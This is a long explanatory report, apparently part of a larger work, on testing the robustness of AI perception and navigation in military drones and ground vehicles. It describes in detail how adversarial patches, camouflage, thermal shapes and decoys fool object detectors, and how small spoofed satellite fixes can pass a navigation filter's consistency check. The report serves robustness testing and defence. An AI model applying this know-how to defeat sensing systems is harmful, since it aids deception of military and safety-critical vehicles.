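# Assessing the robustness of AI decision systems in military unmanned vehicles

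## How an unmanned vehicle turns sensor data into decisions, and what robustness means

An unmanned system consists of an air, land or sea vehicle with no crew on board, its control station and its software. For most of the history of such vehicles, an operator watched video from the vehicle and steered it by radio. Machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules, has shifted part of the operator's work to the vehicle. Learned components now recognise objects in camera images, help to navigate and, in some systems, choose what to approach. They can do this well under the conditions their developers trained them for. Outside those conditions they sometimes fail in ways no human operator would, and an opponent has good reason to look for such failures. Assessing robustness means finding out, before the vehicle enters service, which changes in its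 surroundings it can cope with.

Suppose a small reconnaissance drone has lost its radio link, so nobody can see its video or correct its course. Its task is to fly to a given site, find a truck there, photograph it and return. Because the drone carries no weapon, success is easy to define. It must return to base with a usable photograph of the right truck.

### From sensor to steering

The drone's sensors are a camera, a satellite navigation receiver, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. A ground robot would probably add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. All of these devices output measurements rather than labels such as "truck". The camera, for example, outputs a grid of brightness values about thirty times a second.

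The perception model, a neural network that developers have trained on labelled images, turns that grid into a statement such as "truck, 300 metres ahead". *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), published by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, gives an unusually complete description of such a chain on a single drone, tested at Karlskoga in Sweden. Each pass of the model yields an object class, a box around the object in the image, a confidence value and a time stamp. The engineers aimed for a delay of 30 milliseconds or less per image, since the drone flew at roughly 20 metres per second and covered about 60 centimetres in 30 milliseconds.

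To convert a box in an image into a position on the ground, the drone has to estimate its own position, usually from satellite navigation combined with inertial sensors, and the truck's position relative to itself. Scaleout's drone has no distance sensor, so it calculates distance from the object's known size. It multiplies the camera's focal length by the object's true height, then divides by the object's height in the image. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a truck three metres tall that fills 30 pixels is 300 metres away. The calculation depends on the label, so if the perception model mistakes the truck for a van two metres tall, the drone will estimate that it is 200 metres away, which is 100 metres too close.

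Scaleout reduces such errors by averaging over many images and giving more weight to confident detections. By the company's own figures, a single estimate is off by 0.5 to 5 percent and the averaged position by one to two metres. Averaging reduces jitter, where the estimate is too far left in one image and too far right in the next, but it can't correct an error that is the same in every image. The estimate for the mislabelled truck would stay at 200 metres however many images were averaged.

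The vehicle then chooses an action. A planner computes a route from a map and a goal, while a policy is a rule, often learned, that maps the vehicle's estimate of its surroundings to its next action. For the reconnaissance drone, the actions might be to keep searching, move closer, take the picture, or give up and return. Scaleout's version ranks all detected objects by a weighted score and passes the highest-ranked one to navigation. If that object drops out of view, the drone flies to the object's last known position and keeps searching. This is sensible when a tree line hides the object, but it also means that a wrong estimate, once stored, can steer the vehicle for some time without fresh evidence.

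The last step is flight control, or drive control on land, which converts movement commands into motor speeds. Scaleout does this with a classical feedback rule that runs 30 to 50 times a second and that engineers have understood for generations. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a survey of 237 papers, reports that learned controllers are spreading even in this layer.

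Ground vehicles have much the same structure. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, recently ended its off-road driving programme, RACER. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) describes the programme's product as a "stack" of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle without GPS or a pre-mapped route. In November 2025, soldiers of a US cavalry regiment sent vehicles with this software on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise, a task close to our drone's.

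People collect and label images, train a model on them, shrink it to fit the on-board computer and load it onto the vehicle. They repeat the process because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. Scaleout addresses this by letting each ground station train on its own recordings and share only the resulting changes to the model, which a central system merges and sends back out. RACER's programme manager, Stuart Young, says that retraining for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. Quick retraining helps users but complicates testing, because test results strictly apply only to the version tested. It also gives anyone who can tamper with the data or the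 updates a way to attack the model.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that these parts are tightly coupled. The perception model's output goes straight into planning and control, often with little human oversight or redundancy, so an error can grow as it passes from one stage to the next. They classify attacks by whether they target the data, the training, or the deployed model. By their count, 158 of the 237 papers they collected deal with vision models in general and only 79 with autonomous systems. There is plenty of evidence about fooled image classifiers, but much less about vehicles that do the wrong thing as a result.

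### Why jamming moves the decisions on board

Jamming means transmitting radio noise so that a receiver can't make out the signal meant for it. A remotely steered drone that loses its link must land, turn back or carry on by itself. It can finish the mission only if its onboard computer takes over everything the operator did.

The vehicle's onboard computer is small, which limits the models it can run. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes the resulting trade-off. The most capable models need computing power outside the drone, so they depend on a link the enemy can jam or exploit. Models that fit on board avoid the link but can do less. GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if current hardware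 limits and efficiency trends hold. The estimate covers what a drone could physically carry, not whether such a model would be fast enough, or reliable enough in smoke and confusion.

Unmanned vehicles face constraints beyond weight and memory. TechRadar's interview about Scaleout's work, *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity*, lists power, heat, vibration, weather and electronic warfare among the hardest, along with inconsistent data and the difficulty of updating a mixed fleet safely. Every processor draws on the same battery as the motors. The detector Scaleout uses most takes up around 10.7 megabytes, according to its maker, Ultralytics, which is about as much as a few photographs on a phone.

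A detector of that size can find a truck in an image, but it cannot infer that a truck with flat tyres and grass growing through the cab is a wreck, or that a plywood truck is an odd thing to leave in the open. Losing the link therefore reduces robustness both by forcing the use of a narrower model and by removing the operator, who might have caught the model's mistakes. GovAI expect militaries to field such less robust systems anyway, especially for lower-risk work without weapons, which includes our drone's reconnaissance.

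### How far this has gone

The best documented recent case is ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a Swedish project led by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to build a cheap loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds. It had its first public showing at a winter demonstration in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone detected and located several targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

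People had decided a good deal beforehand. They had set the parameters for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle, and they pressed the button that started the mission. The drone also relied on a map drawn by a human, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A designated pilot stood by as a failsafe, so some link was presumably available. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says the drone did not rely on "continuous radio links", which does not rule out intermittent ones.

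The demonstration is weak evidence of robustness. Tom's Hardware mentions no attempt to jam or deceive the drone, and a single success is little evidence of the failure rate. In its February account of flights at Karlskoga at −18 °C, Scaleout concedes that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models" but gives no detection rate for any conditions. Those flights may have been the same event as the public demonstration with BAE, since the speaker in the TechRadar interview gives the same temperature for it, although Tom's Hardware treats them as a separate test.

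The reports from Ukraine describe greater autonomy, but the evidence for them is weaker. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. OII's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms that the source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. He was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology. By his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then used an on-board model to search for targets and attack them, with no link and no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

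Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test. An unnamed unit ran it and afterwards sent piloted drones to look at the area, where they found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. No recording of the attack exists, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026). Kokhanovskyy says the test was a one-off, and Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* explains that it was not repeated because the ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Two months after the story broke, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified the report with "if confirmed" and dated the test to around mid-2024.

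The July report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, recounts it in a Homeland Security Newswire commentary, *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026). The wreck contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. Areej's account is second-hand, and the commanders' conclusion is an inference from missing hardware. If the antenna really was absent, nobody was steering the drone at the end, but it is still unclear whether the software picked out a target or merely followed a route and hit what lay on it.

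Even if both claims are true, a tester could learn almost nothing about robustness from them. Kokhanovskyy's drones were instructed to attack everything in an area, so they hardly needed to distinguish one kind of object from another, which is the hard part of our reconnaissance drone's task. And without video or a link, there is no record of what the drones missed or misidentified.

### What robustness means

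Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define robustness as the ability of a system to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. The behaviour must be specified because nobody can test the claim that a drone is simply "robust". A testable claim states what is being assessed, the required behaviour with a pass mark, and the conditions. For the drone, it might be that the perception model finds at least 95 percent of trucks in fog, down to a visibility of 500 metres. Passing that test would not show that the model can find trucks in dust, let alone a truck that someone has disguised.

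Natural robustness means behaving acceptably under changes nobody intended, such as fog, dust or a new landscape. Adversarial robustness means behaving acceptably under changes an opponent chooses. The same physical change, such as mud on a truck, can arise either way. But mud from the road lands at random, whereas a soldier applying mud can try several patterns and keep one that makes the system fail.

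An opponent's success depends on his means, so a test has to specify them in advance. A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and changing any part of it changes the test. In the example, the opponent wants to keep the drone from photographing the truck. He knows that drones of this kind use small camera-based detectors. He can cover the truck, park other objects beside it and transmit radio signals, but he cannot tamper with the drone's software.

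An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, especially its weights, which are the numbers set during training. An attacker with black-box access can at most observe the model's outputs. Owotogbe and colleagues use the same terms for auditors and add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and code. An opponent watching a drone over a hostile site starts with less than a laboratory would call black-box access, because he sees only where the drone flies. But if the drone carries its model on board and crashes, the opponent could recover the model. GovAI gives the theft of model weights as one reason leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones. A careful tester therefore assumes white-box access in at least one test, to see how bad an attack could get.

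### Two ways of writing down the worst case

The first formula concerns a single model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer, such as "truck". The model is f, δ (delta) is a change to the image, and Δ (capital delta) is the set of changes the threat model permits. L is the loss, a number that grows with the error; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The maximum gives the loss under the most damaging permitted change to each image, and E, the expected value, averages these losses over all the images the model may receive. With the simple loss, a value of 0.3 means the attacker can cause errors on 30 percent of images. The remaining 70 percent is the model's robust accuracy, provided the tester has found the worst changes. Testers studying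 natural robustness would replace the maximum with an average over ordinary weather.

Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for each image. An opponent who paints his truck the night before must use one pattern for all the angles from which the drone might see it. With the same set Δ, he can do at most as much damage as an attacker who can change each image separately, and usually less.

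The second formula concerns the whole vehicle:

$$\min_{a \in A}\; \Pr(\text{success} \mid a)$$

Now a is a complete strategy for the opponent, such as covering the truck and jamming satellite navigation on the approach, and A is the set of strategies the threat model permits. Pr(success | a) is the probability that the mission succeeds against that strategy, given that wind, light and the flight path vary between missions. The minimum is the probability of success against the most damaging strategy in A. Because A includes doing nothing, the minimum can never exceed the success rate without interference.

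Either the perception model's score or the mission's success rate can be high while the other is low. Suppose the drone takes 300 images while circling the site for ten seconds, and needs 20 detections to fix the truck's position and photograph it. If the perception model misses the truck in four images out of ten, it scores only 60 percent. But the drone can still expect 180 detections, nine times what it needs, so the mission will almost certainly succeed as long as the misses are random. An attack that requires altering individual pixels in the camera's data may also ruin the model's score without affecting the mission, because an opponent on the ground has no access to those pixels.

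Errors are more dangerous when they all occur under the same condition. Suppose a better model is right on 9,900 of 10,000 test images, and the 100 errors all show trucks under a certain striped tarpaulin. Such tarpaulins are rare, so the test score and the success rate against randomly chosen trucks are both near 99 percent. If the opponent finds out and covers a truck with one, the same model fails on all of the 300 images. Averaging cannot help because the error never varies, so the probability of success drops to about zero while the test score stays the same. An adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern computed to make a perception model err, deliberately causes this kind of consistent failure.

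Testing the model alone would also miss failures that arise between components, such as the mislabelled truck placed 100 metres from where it stood. Owotogbe and colleagues count this among the field's open difficulties, because it is hard to know whether testing the model is enough when failures come from several parts interacting. The mission formula covers such failures in principle, but nobody can compute it because A contains more strategies than anyone could fly against. Testers try a few and report the worst result, so the true minimum may be lower. Even for a single strategy, twenty successes in twenty flights show only that the success rate exceeds 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result also depends on which strategies A includes, and the drone passes with 99 percent if the striped tarpaulin is missing from A.

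## Deceiving cameras and object detectors

The striped tarpaulin is a made-up example, but real detectors have similar weaknesses, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can find them by calculation. He only has to change what is in front of the camera, so he can deceive a properly developed, fully working drone without tampering with its training or planting a backdoor.

### Why trained detectors make such mistakes

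Training adjusts a detector's weights until its outputs match the labels people gave the training images. The detector can learn to identify trucks by any pattern of pixels that usually accompanies the label "truck", not just by the wheels and cab a person would look for. These patterns include textures too faint for a person to notice and the kind of ground where trucks tend to park.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues showed how useful the faint patterns can be. They made small changes to photographs so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for example. Then they labelled the altered photographs with the network's wrong answers and trained a second network only on these. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the second network classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something true about cats from changes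 that people can hardly see.

In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined which parts of overhead images most influenced detectors and found that the area around a target played an important role. They then placed computed patterns beside targets, without covering them, and report that detectors missed the targets.

Small changes to many pixels also add up. A very simple detector might multiply each pixel value by a weight and sum the results, which gives a score of

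$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

An attacker can shift every pixel value by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then raises the score, by a total of ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values. Random noise of the same strength also shifts all of them, but about half the shifts raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net effect of the noise grows only with the square root of the number of values, so the attacker's change moves the score roughly a thousand times as far.

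Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that they behave much like one when the input changes only slightly. Many tiny changes to an image's pixels can therefore add up to a large change in the output. This is why a detector can have good natural robustness, coping well with a grainy camera, and still fail under a change too slight to see.

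An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. The attacker looks for the change

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where x, y, f and L mean the same as before. The condition under "max" says that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. With white-box access the search is quick, because the attacker can calculate how the loss responds to every pixel at once. (A certified radius is a guarantee that no change below a stated size will succeed.)

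### From pixels to printed patterns

An opponent on the ground can't change the image's pixels directly. He can put an object into the scene, but he doesn't choose the angle, distance or lighting when the camera records it.

At first this looked like a serious obstacle. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recounts the early experiments. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that this weakened the attack. Lu and colleagues confirmed the loss for other angles and distances in a 2017 paper whose title began "No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples". Three of its four authors published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* later the same year.

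The remedy that most later work uses comes from Athalye and colleagues, whose *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* also dates from 2017. They stopped optimising for a single image and optimised for the average over many simulated views. For a patch P meant to hide an object, the goal becomes

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\,s\big(f(x \oplus t(P))\big)\Big]$$

Here t is a random change of size, rotation, brightness or contrast, and x ⊕ t(P) is the image x with the changed patch pasted in. The score s is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains any object. Researchers usually add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

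A patch, like a coat of paint, has to work from every view, which makes it less effective in any single view. But it doesn't have to be faint, so it can completely replace the pixels inside its borders.

The average covers only simulated conditions. Whether a patch works in a real field depends on how well the simulated views match what the drone's camera records there.

### Patches seen from above

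In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues asked whether a patch could hide a parked aircraft from software that searches drone footage. Most of the team worked at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and two worked at the Dutch defence ministry. They digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images. Any cover makes an aircraft harder to recognise, so they compared each computed patch with a random-noise patch of the same size.

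The team measured average precision, which combines the share of aircraft found with the share of detections that are right. Without a patch it was 100 percent by construction, because the team took the detector's own output on the clean images as the correct answer. On top of the aircraft, a small noise patch lowered it to 94.0 percent and a small computed patch to 37.8 percent. Larger noise and computed patches lowered it to 52.3 and 5.6 percent respectively. The small computed patch's effect therefore came almost entirely from its pattern, while about half of the larger one's effect came from covering the aircraft. A computed patch beside the aircraft was much less effective, lowering average precision to 83.3 percent, compared with 99.0 percent for noise.

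The TNO team never printed a patch. They expected the effect to carry over to a printed one because they had varied the patch's size, rotation and contrast while calculating it, and because other groups had already fooled person detectors with printed patterns.

Du and colleagues, from two universities in Adelaide, did print their patches. They trained a car detector on about 20,000 overhead images and computed the patches with full knowledge of that detector. They then filmed three cars from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Some patches lay on the car's roof, while others were strips on the ground around it. For each car, they divided the detector's average confidence with the patch by its average confidence without it, so 1 means the patch had no effect and 0 means the detector no longer detected the car.

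| Car | Street, roof patch, sun | Street, roof patch, shade | Street, roof patch, moving | Street, ground strips, sun | Car park, roof patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 | 0.509 (sun) |
| White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 | 0.746 (sun) |
| Blue | – | – | – | – | 0.208 (shade) |

A given ratio hides the car only if it brings the car's score below the confidence threshold at which the detector reports an object. If that threshold is 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 goes undetected at a ratio of 0.25, because its score drops to about 0.23. At a ratio of 0.75 it still scores about 0.67 and is detected. On the street, the roof patch would hide an average car in every condition tested. In the car park, the white car would still be detected, and the grey one would fall just below the threshold. The paper's text gives the largest reduction as 85 percent,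 but the largest in its table is 80 percent.

The ranking also changed outdoors. On screen, the ground strips cut the detector's confidence by 81 percent and the roof patch cut it by 71 percent. In the street, the roof patch did better on both cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, plausibly attribute this to the roof patch moving with the car and staying in view, whereas small errors in placing the strips change how they lie relative to the car.

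Woo and Lee credit the outdoor figures in their table to Du and colleagues and repeat the same values, so these figures shouldn't count as a second field test. Their digital results are new, and they show why TNO's comparison with noise matters. The detector's average precision was 56 percent on clean images. It fell to 20 percent with a random pattern on the car's roof and to 6 percent with a computed one, so covering part of the car caused most of the drop. Simulated weather without a patch lowered it to 34 percent.

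### Drones that follow people, thermal cameras and lidar

All of these results are detector scores. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) also tested how the drone responds. Its drones follow a person by camera and keep their distance by keeping the box around that person at a constant size in the image. This is a simpler version of the calculation that placed the mislabelled truck 100 metres too close. The team printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking model shrink its box to a small part of the pattern. A shrinking box normally means the person is walking away, so the drone moves closer.

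The team scored recorded video by how often the box shrank enough, averaging over stricter and looser definitions of "enough". Even a score of 50 percent can mean that the drone halves its distance every time. The computed patterns averaged 53.6 percent against the four models for which the team had computed them. An umbrella with a plain photograph of the person on it reached 36.0 percent, which is high for something that needs no computation. When both the person and the place were new, the computed pattern fell to 34.0 percent and the photograph to 12.6 percent.

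In the physical trial, somebody carried the drone forward by hand until the box had regained its original size. The team tried the strongest patterns on two of the models, and every run with them ended within half a metre of the umbrella. The paper also counts a run as successful if it ends within nine metres, but the runs began 6 to 12 metres away, so some met that standard at the start. Because the drone wasn't flying, the runs don't show how wind or the drone's own motion would affect the result.

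Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, not the light they reflect, so attacks that rely on colour patterns do not simply carry over, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out. Attackers alter the pattern of heat instead. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier attempts that used heat sources or insulating material. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), Yong, Wang and colleagues computed the outline of a piece of heat-blocking material and report that people carrying it evaded a detector in over 88 percent of cases at more than 25 metres. A truck is harder than a person to hide from a thermal camera, since its engine and exhaust stay hot for some time after it parks.

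Lidar records shape, so paint matters much less. An attacker can add an object whose shape confuses the detector, or interfere with the laser pulses so that phantom objects appear or real ones disappear. The evidence on lidar attacks is thinner than for cameras. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that existing robustness tests for lidar mostly cover weather, sensor noise and lost beams and leave hostile signals largely unexplored, and that attack studies still rely on early detectors that process one scan at a time. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* that physical attacks on lidar are hard to reproduce because set-ups and hardware differ between laboratories, though their own simulated attacks carried over to a real sensor.

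### How much survives outdoors

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invites research teams to join a programme for testing military AI, gives good reasons to doubt that these attacks would work in a war. It argues that researchers have shown most attacks only in controlled settings, with "pristine control of input/training data and unrestricted access to model components". In the field, a patch has to work despite changes in viewing angle, light, weather and glare, and both the drone and the target may be moving. DARPA therefore treats the earlier results as an upper bound and considers it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice.

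That reading seems right, but the bound applies only to the attack that the researchers tried. Du and colleagues' ground strips were more effective than the alternative in digital tests but less effective in the street, so a tester who takes only the patch that did best in the laboratory into the field may miss the more dangerous one.

Distance favours the drone because its camera captures less of a patch's detail from farther away. With the camera from the earlier example, a three-metre truck spans 30 pixels at 300 metres, and a patch one metre high spans 10, too few to preserve a detailed pattern. At 60 metres the same patch spans 50 pixels. Xie and colleagues found that their umbrella worked well up to 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40, but they measured this with a phone camera much sharper than the one on their drone. In the Adelaide tests, the roof patch was clearly weaker from 60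 metres than from 40 on both the grey and the white car, but the site and the pattern also differed, so distance may not be the only cause.

A drone that has to photograph its target must come close, but it may detect the truck before it is near enough for the patch to work. If the drone stores the truck's position, as Scaleout's software does, hiding the truck at close range may be too late. A realistic test therefore starts at the distance where the drone could first detect the truck, even though a patch works best much closer in.

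There is little evidence on the effect of light. The closest to a measurement of glare is a comparison of sun and shade in Adelaide. The grey car's ratio hardly changed (0.251 and 0.255), while the patch on the white car worked less well in the sun (0.285 against 0.197 in the shade). The comparison covered only two cars on one street, so it is weak evidence for other conditions, such as wet paint at sunset.

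Much of the evidence on viewing angle comes from simulators and toy cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a computed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model, photographed from various angles and distances. It fooled detectors in 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the type of detector. The success rate was lower than in simulation, mainly because, according to the authors, the simulated scenes didn't match the test site. The "real-world tests" in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models. Such tests provide some evidence about angle but very little about haze or dirt. A 1:18 car photographed from 3.3 metres fills as much of the picture as a real car at 60 metres, but the light crosses only 3.3 metres of air and the model doesn't collect mud.

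Attacks lose most of their strength when the attacker doesn't know the model. Xie and colleagues' strongest patterns averaged 53.6 percent on the models they were made for and 4.0 percent on the others. An earlier version of the pattern transferred better, at 13.1 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because one of these earlier patterns looks rather like a standing person, so it depends less on the quirks of a particular model.

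Studies of painted vehicles seem to disagree about whether camouflage made for one model works on another. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports that it generally fails on other driving models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its patterns work across models, though its physical test used phone photographs of patterns projected onto small model vehicles. The results probably differ partly because the attacks had different aims. The first tried to make the vehicle appear slightly displaced, which depends on how a particular model converts images into positions, and the largest displacement on an unfamiliar model was 13 centimetres. The second had the cruder aim of lowering a detector's confidence in a vehicle, and different detectors may well share the features this disturbs.

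The best test on finished products concerns cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide traffic signs from four recent production cars, using printed patterns from three published methods and no access to the cars' software. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Poor replication is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were computed for. The test conditions also favored the attacker, with sunny afternoons and a speed of five miles an hour.

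Wang and colleagues think memory is a major reason the attacks failed on the road. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment the car could detect it. When the team allowed for this, the success rates of some attacks fell from 50 to 90 percent on the usual measure to 6.6 percent or less, even with white-box access. But memory can't explain all the failures. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. For these cars, the simpler explanation is that the patterns didn't suit an unfamiliar model.

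Memory makes hiding a real object harder than faking one. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign nine times out of ten has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it all 20 times. A fake sign that fools the detector only one time in ten has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of fooling it at least once. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the true gap is smaller. The gap also exists for our reconnaissance drone, which takes 300 images and needs 20 detections. An opponent must defeat at least 281 images to hide the truck, but needs only 20 false detections to fake one.

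Even so, an unpublished model is not safe. Xie and colleagues also tried their umbrellas on three commercial drones whose tracking models they didn't know, and report captures and crashes despite the low transfer scores. Du and colleagues add that a developer may have used an open-source detector, which the attacker can download.

### Deception without a computer

An attacker who can't obtain the model can still use decoys. A decoy requires no knowledge of the model's weights because it presents the features by which both people and detectors recognise the real object. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of an American rocket launcher and that, according to a Ukrainian official, they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. As far as the report shows, the decoys fooled people watching drone video, so it is good evidence that decoys work,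 but not that software is easier to fool than people are.

A better-known case comes from Engels, a Russian air base, where satellite photographs in September 2023 showed strategic bombers with car tyres laid across their wings and bodies. Commentators at first suggested that the tyres might protect the aircraft from small drones or mask their heat. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. The defence news site The War Zone reported her remarks.

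The photographs clearly show tyres on the aircraft. Their purpose is less certain, because Moore released no test data and Russia has not publicly confirmed her account. The TNO study gives her account some support. Its large patches of random noise cut average precision on aircraft by almost half, even though they were not optimised to deceive a detector. A row of tyres also breaks up the surface of a wing, though it differs from a noise patch, and few training images can have shown aircraft with tyres on their wings. No published data show whether the tyres affected any real weapon.

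The third story comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology. He heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people by having a group of Marines walk around in front of it. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree and walked.

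The failure is easy to explain as distribution shift. The system had learned from people walking upright, and its training data didn't include somersaulting people or moving boxes. A human sentry would have noticed the box at once. However, the story is one official's recollection, retold in a book, without a published detection rate or a description of the model. We also can't tell from it how the system would have done after another week of training with boxes and somersaults. A test team can repeat the exercise cheaply, provided it lets the people playing the opponent choose their own tricks instead of working through a list the developers wrote.

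## False position signals and conflicting sensors

An opponent can also give the drone a false position without tampering with its camera. The drone may then photograph the wrong truck even though its perception model works correctly.

### How the drone estimates its position

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals from several satellites took to arrive and calculates its position from the delays. (GPS is the American system; GNSS is the general term.) Outdoors, the calculated position is usually off by a few metres, and the error doesn't grow during the flight. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but they measure only changes in motion. The drone adds up their readings from its last known position, so small errors accumulate.

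A camera can help through visual odometry or map matching. Visual odometry tracks how the ground shifts from one image to the next, and its error also grows with distance. Map matching compares each image with a stored satellite picture and gives a fresh position each time, as long as the ground still looks like the picture.

The drone combines these sources with a Kalman filter, a program that weighs each source by its expected error. The filter first predicts the drone's position from the previous estimate and the motion since then. When a satellite fix arrives, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the fix. In one dimension,

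$$\hat{x} = x_p + K\,(z - x_p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

Here x_p is the prediction, z is the satellite fix, and σ_p and σ_z are their expected errors. If the expected errors are 1.8 and 2.4 metres, K is 0.36, so the new estimate lies 36 percent of the way from the prediction to the fix.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming can block satellite signals as well as the radio link. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) defines spoofing as the deliberate fabrication of satellite signals to mislead a receiver. Most civil signals carry no proof of who sent them. Military signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate.

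A jammed receiver reports no position, so the drone can switch to its other sensors and allow for a growing error. This works only if an operator or the system detects the loss. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, describe the cruise liner Royal Majesty, whose GPS antenna cable came loose shortly after she left Bermuda in June 1995. The navigation unit switched to extrapolating from compass and speed, and the crew didn't notice. The ship was 31 kilometres off her track when she ran aground near Nantucket. Spoofing is harder to detect because the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal.

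### The consistency check

The filter has some protection because it compares each fix with its prediction before using it. The expected discrepancy is √(σ_p² + σ_z²), which is 3 metres in the example. Suppose the designers set the rejection limit at three times that, or 9 metres. If the reported position jumps by 50 metres, the filter discards the fix and uses its prediction instead. But a false fix 5 metres from the prediction passes, since genuine fixes are sometimes that far off, and it shifts the estimate by 1.8 metres.

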